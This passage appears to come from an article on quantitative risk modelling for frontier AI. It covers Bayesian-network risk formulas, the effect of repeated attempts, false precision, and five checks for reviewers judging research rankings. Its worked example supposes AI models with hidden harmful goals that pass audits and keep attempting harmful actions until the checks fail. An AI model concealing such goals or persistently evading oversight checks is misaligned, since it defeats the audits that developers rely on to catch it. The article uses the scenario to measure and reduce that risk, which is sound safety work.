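SaferAI's methodology uses Bayesian networks too, so it matters whether the earlier formulas still hold for them. They do, with some exceptions.

Each event in a Bayesian network has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. To calculate the risk, the analyst lists every complete set of outcomes in which the top event occurs, multiplies the matching table entries, and adds the products:

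R = sum over sets of outcomes of (product of one table entry for each event)

Each product contains only one entry from each table, so no entry is squared. The entry for an event not occurring is 1 − p, which is also linear in p. The risk is therefore multilinear in the probabilities, so Birnbaum importance is exact for a change in any one of them. A fault tree is a special case in which each gate's table contains only 0s and 1s.

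As before, a parameter that sets several entries can produce a curve. So can conditioning on evidence. Suppose an AI model has passed its audits, and that audits never raise a false alarm. The probability that it nevertheless has harmful goals is

a·u / (a·u + 1 − a)

The probability is not linear in u because u appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Lowering u from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers the probability by 0.0316, while the derivative-based estimate is 0.0306. The error is small here, but recalculating the probability at the new value of u avoids it.

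Repeated attempts cause a much larger problem. SaferAI's method can produce both the annual probability of at least one successful incident and the expected harm. These two measures can rank research differently because every attempt has the same probability of success. The next table shows the percentage by which each research direction lowers the probability of at least one success in the example, if attempts are independent and continue all year.

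| Attempts per year | Better audits | Better checking method | Safer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 75% | 52% | 20% |
| 34 | 75% | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.9% | 20% |

An AI model that keeps trying will eventually get past even the better checks. Audits and training remain valuable because they make such a model less likely to be deployed. But checks reduce the expected number of successful actions by 67%, regardless of the number of attempts.

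If a single success would be the catastrophe, the annual probability is the right output. If each success adds a similar amount of harm, the expected number of successes is better. The choice also depends on how the developer responds. If it withdraws the AI model after catching the first attempt, there are no later attempts and the first row applies. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are static and leave out such responses.

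### Does the arithmetic give false precision?

One obvious objection is that calculations with invented inputs make guesses look like measurements. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts similarly warned that, when evidence is sparse, a more detailed model may give a "false sense of accuracy" while its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Nobody can test the results against historical records, as actuaries do with flood models, because the catastrophes being modeled haven't happened.

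High confidence in an overall conclusion is especially hard to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The conclusion depends on seven components, and 95% confidence in it requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The researchers expected this to be very difficult for judgements about the future, but they also found that trying to estimate the numbers could improve the argument.

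A model can rank interventions correctly without estimating total damage accurately. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still agree on the order of the interventions, which they consider a positive sign. Agreement is a positive sign only if the models differ in the assumptions that determine the order. Because a cancels out of the comparison between audits and checks, two teams with very different values of a would get the same order if they shared the other assumptions, including that better audits would lower u to 0.10, and their agreement would not be evidence for those assumptions.

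An informal ranking needs the same assumptions but leaves them unstated, which is the best reply to the objection. In the example, a funder who simply prefers audits to checks is assuming that the new audits will miss fewer than about 13 in 100 AI models with harmful goals. If the funder writes down the break-even value and a range for each input, other people can dispute that assumption.

A little evidence suggests that experts can catch bad estimates. SaferAI's researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. But this was only one person, and cybersecurity has many recorded incidents. A reviewer of misalignment estimates would have much less to compare them with.

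Replacing a single number with a range doesn't help when the range is just as poorly supported. If experts guess that successful audit research would leave u between 0.04 and 0.12, audits rank first throughout the range and the result looks robust. If the range were 0.04 to 0.25, the ranking would depend on the value of u. Reporting the narrower range without evidence for it makes the false precision worse, because readers will assume that the analyst has already accounted for the uncertainty.

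A break-even tests a model's inputs but not its structure. If the three checks always miss together instead of independently, research on checks removes only 38% of the risk instead of 67%, and the break-even for u rises from 0.130 to 0.246. An audit miss rate of 0.21 would then put audits first instead of second. Testing a range of values for m or u would not reveal this. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. They recommend using several models with different structures. For a ranking, reporting the order from each model is more informative than averaging the models.

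Informal judgement can also include things that a formula leaves out. As SaferAI's paper notes, experts asked about a whole outcome can draw on implicit knowledge of many ways it could happen, while a detailed model covers only the ways its builders wrote down. If experienced people disagree with a calculated ranking, the analyst should look for ways the model has missed before concluding that those people are wrong.

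### A reviewer's checks

Reviewers have little established guidance for judging such work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems. Reviewers can still find the most damaging faults in a ranking by asking five questions.

1. What change does each measure assume? A faulty ranking typically has a column headed "importance" or "criticality" and never gives a new value for any parameter. Several items tied at 100% suggest that the author set parameters to zero. If the safeguard that already works best comes first, the author may have used Birnbaum importance or RAW. The reviewer should ask for each line in the form "if this parameter falls from A to B, the risk falls from C to D". An author who can't supply B hasn't estimated what the research would achieve.

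2. Do several events share a parameter? Warning signs include identical probabilities for similar safeguards, separate rows for the first, second and third check, and an estimated reduction larger than the total risk. The word "independent" may appear only in an appendix, or nowhere. The reviewer should ask for one run in which everything the research affects changes together, and another in which the similar safeguards always fail together. It is also worth asking how many attempts the risk figure covers.

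3. Where do the sizes of the changes come from? One round number for every direction, such as "a 50% improvement", usually means that nobody looked at the evidence separately. Another bad sign is a figure copied from a study without its starting value, or a benchmark score that the author uses directly as a real-world miss rate. The reviewer should compare the sources too. If one direction's estimate comes from the best result in a paper and another's from an average, the ranking partly reflects that difference.

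4. Does the order survive the plausible range? A ranking that reports 67.4% and 75.0% without ranges hasn't addressed this. Nor has one that calls itself robust because the author varied each input by 10%, when experts disagree by a factor of three. But overlapping ranges don't prove that the order is uncertain. If a could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, audits remove between 0.0021 and 0.0064, and checks between 0.0019 and 0.0058. The ranges overlap almost completely, yet audits are ahead at every value of a because it affects both equally. The reviewer should ask for the range of the difference between the two directions.

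5. What does the author report when the order doesn't survive? Often the limitations section admits that the top two could swap, while the summary still numbers them first and second. Sometimes the author breaks the tie with a preference that appears nowhere in the model. A better summary would state which comparisons hold and what decides the others. For the example with one attempt, it could read: "Audits and checks both remove more risk than training or security. Audits come first if they miss fewer than about 13 in 100 AI models with harmful goals, or fewer than about 25 in 100 if the checks always fail together." If nobody can say which side of those values is more likely, the two should share first place.
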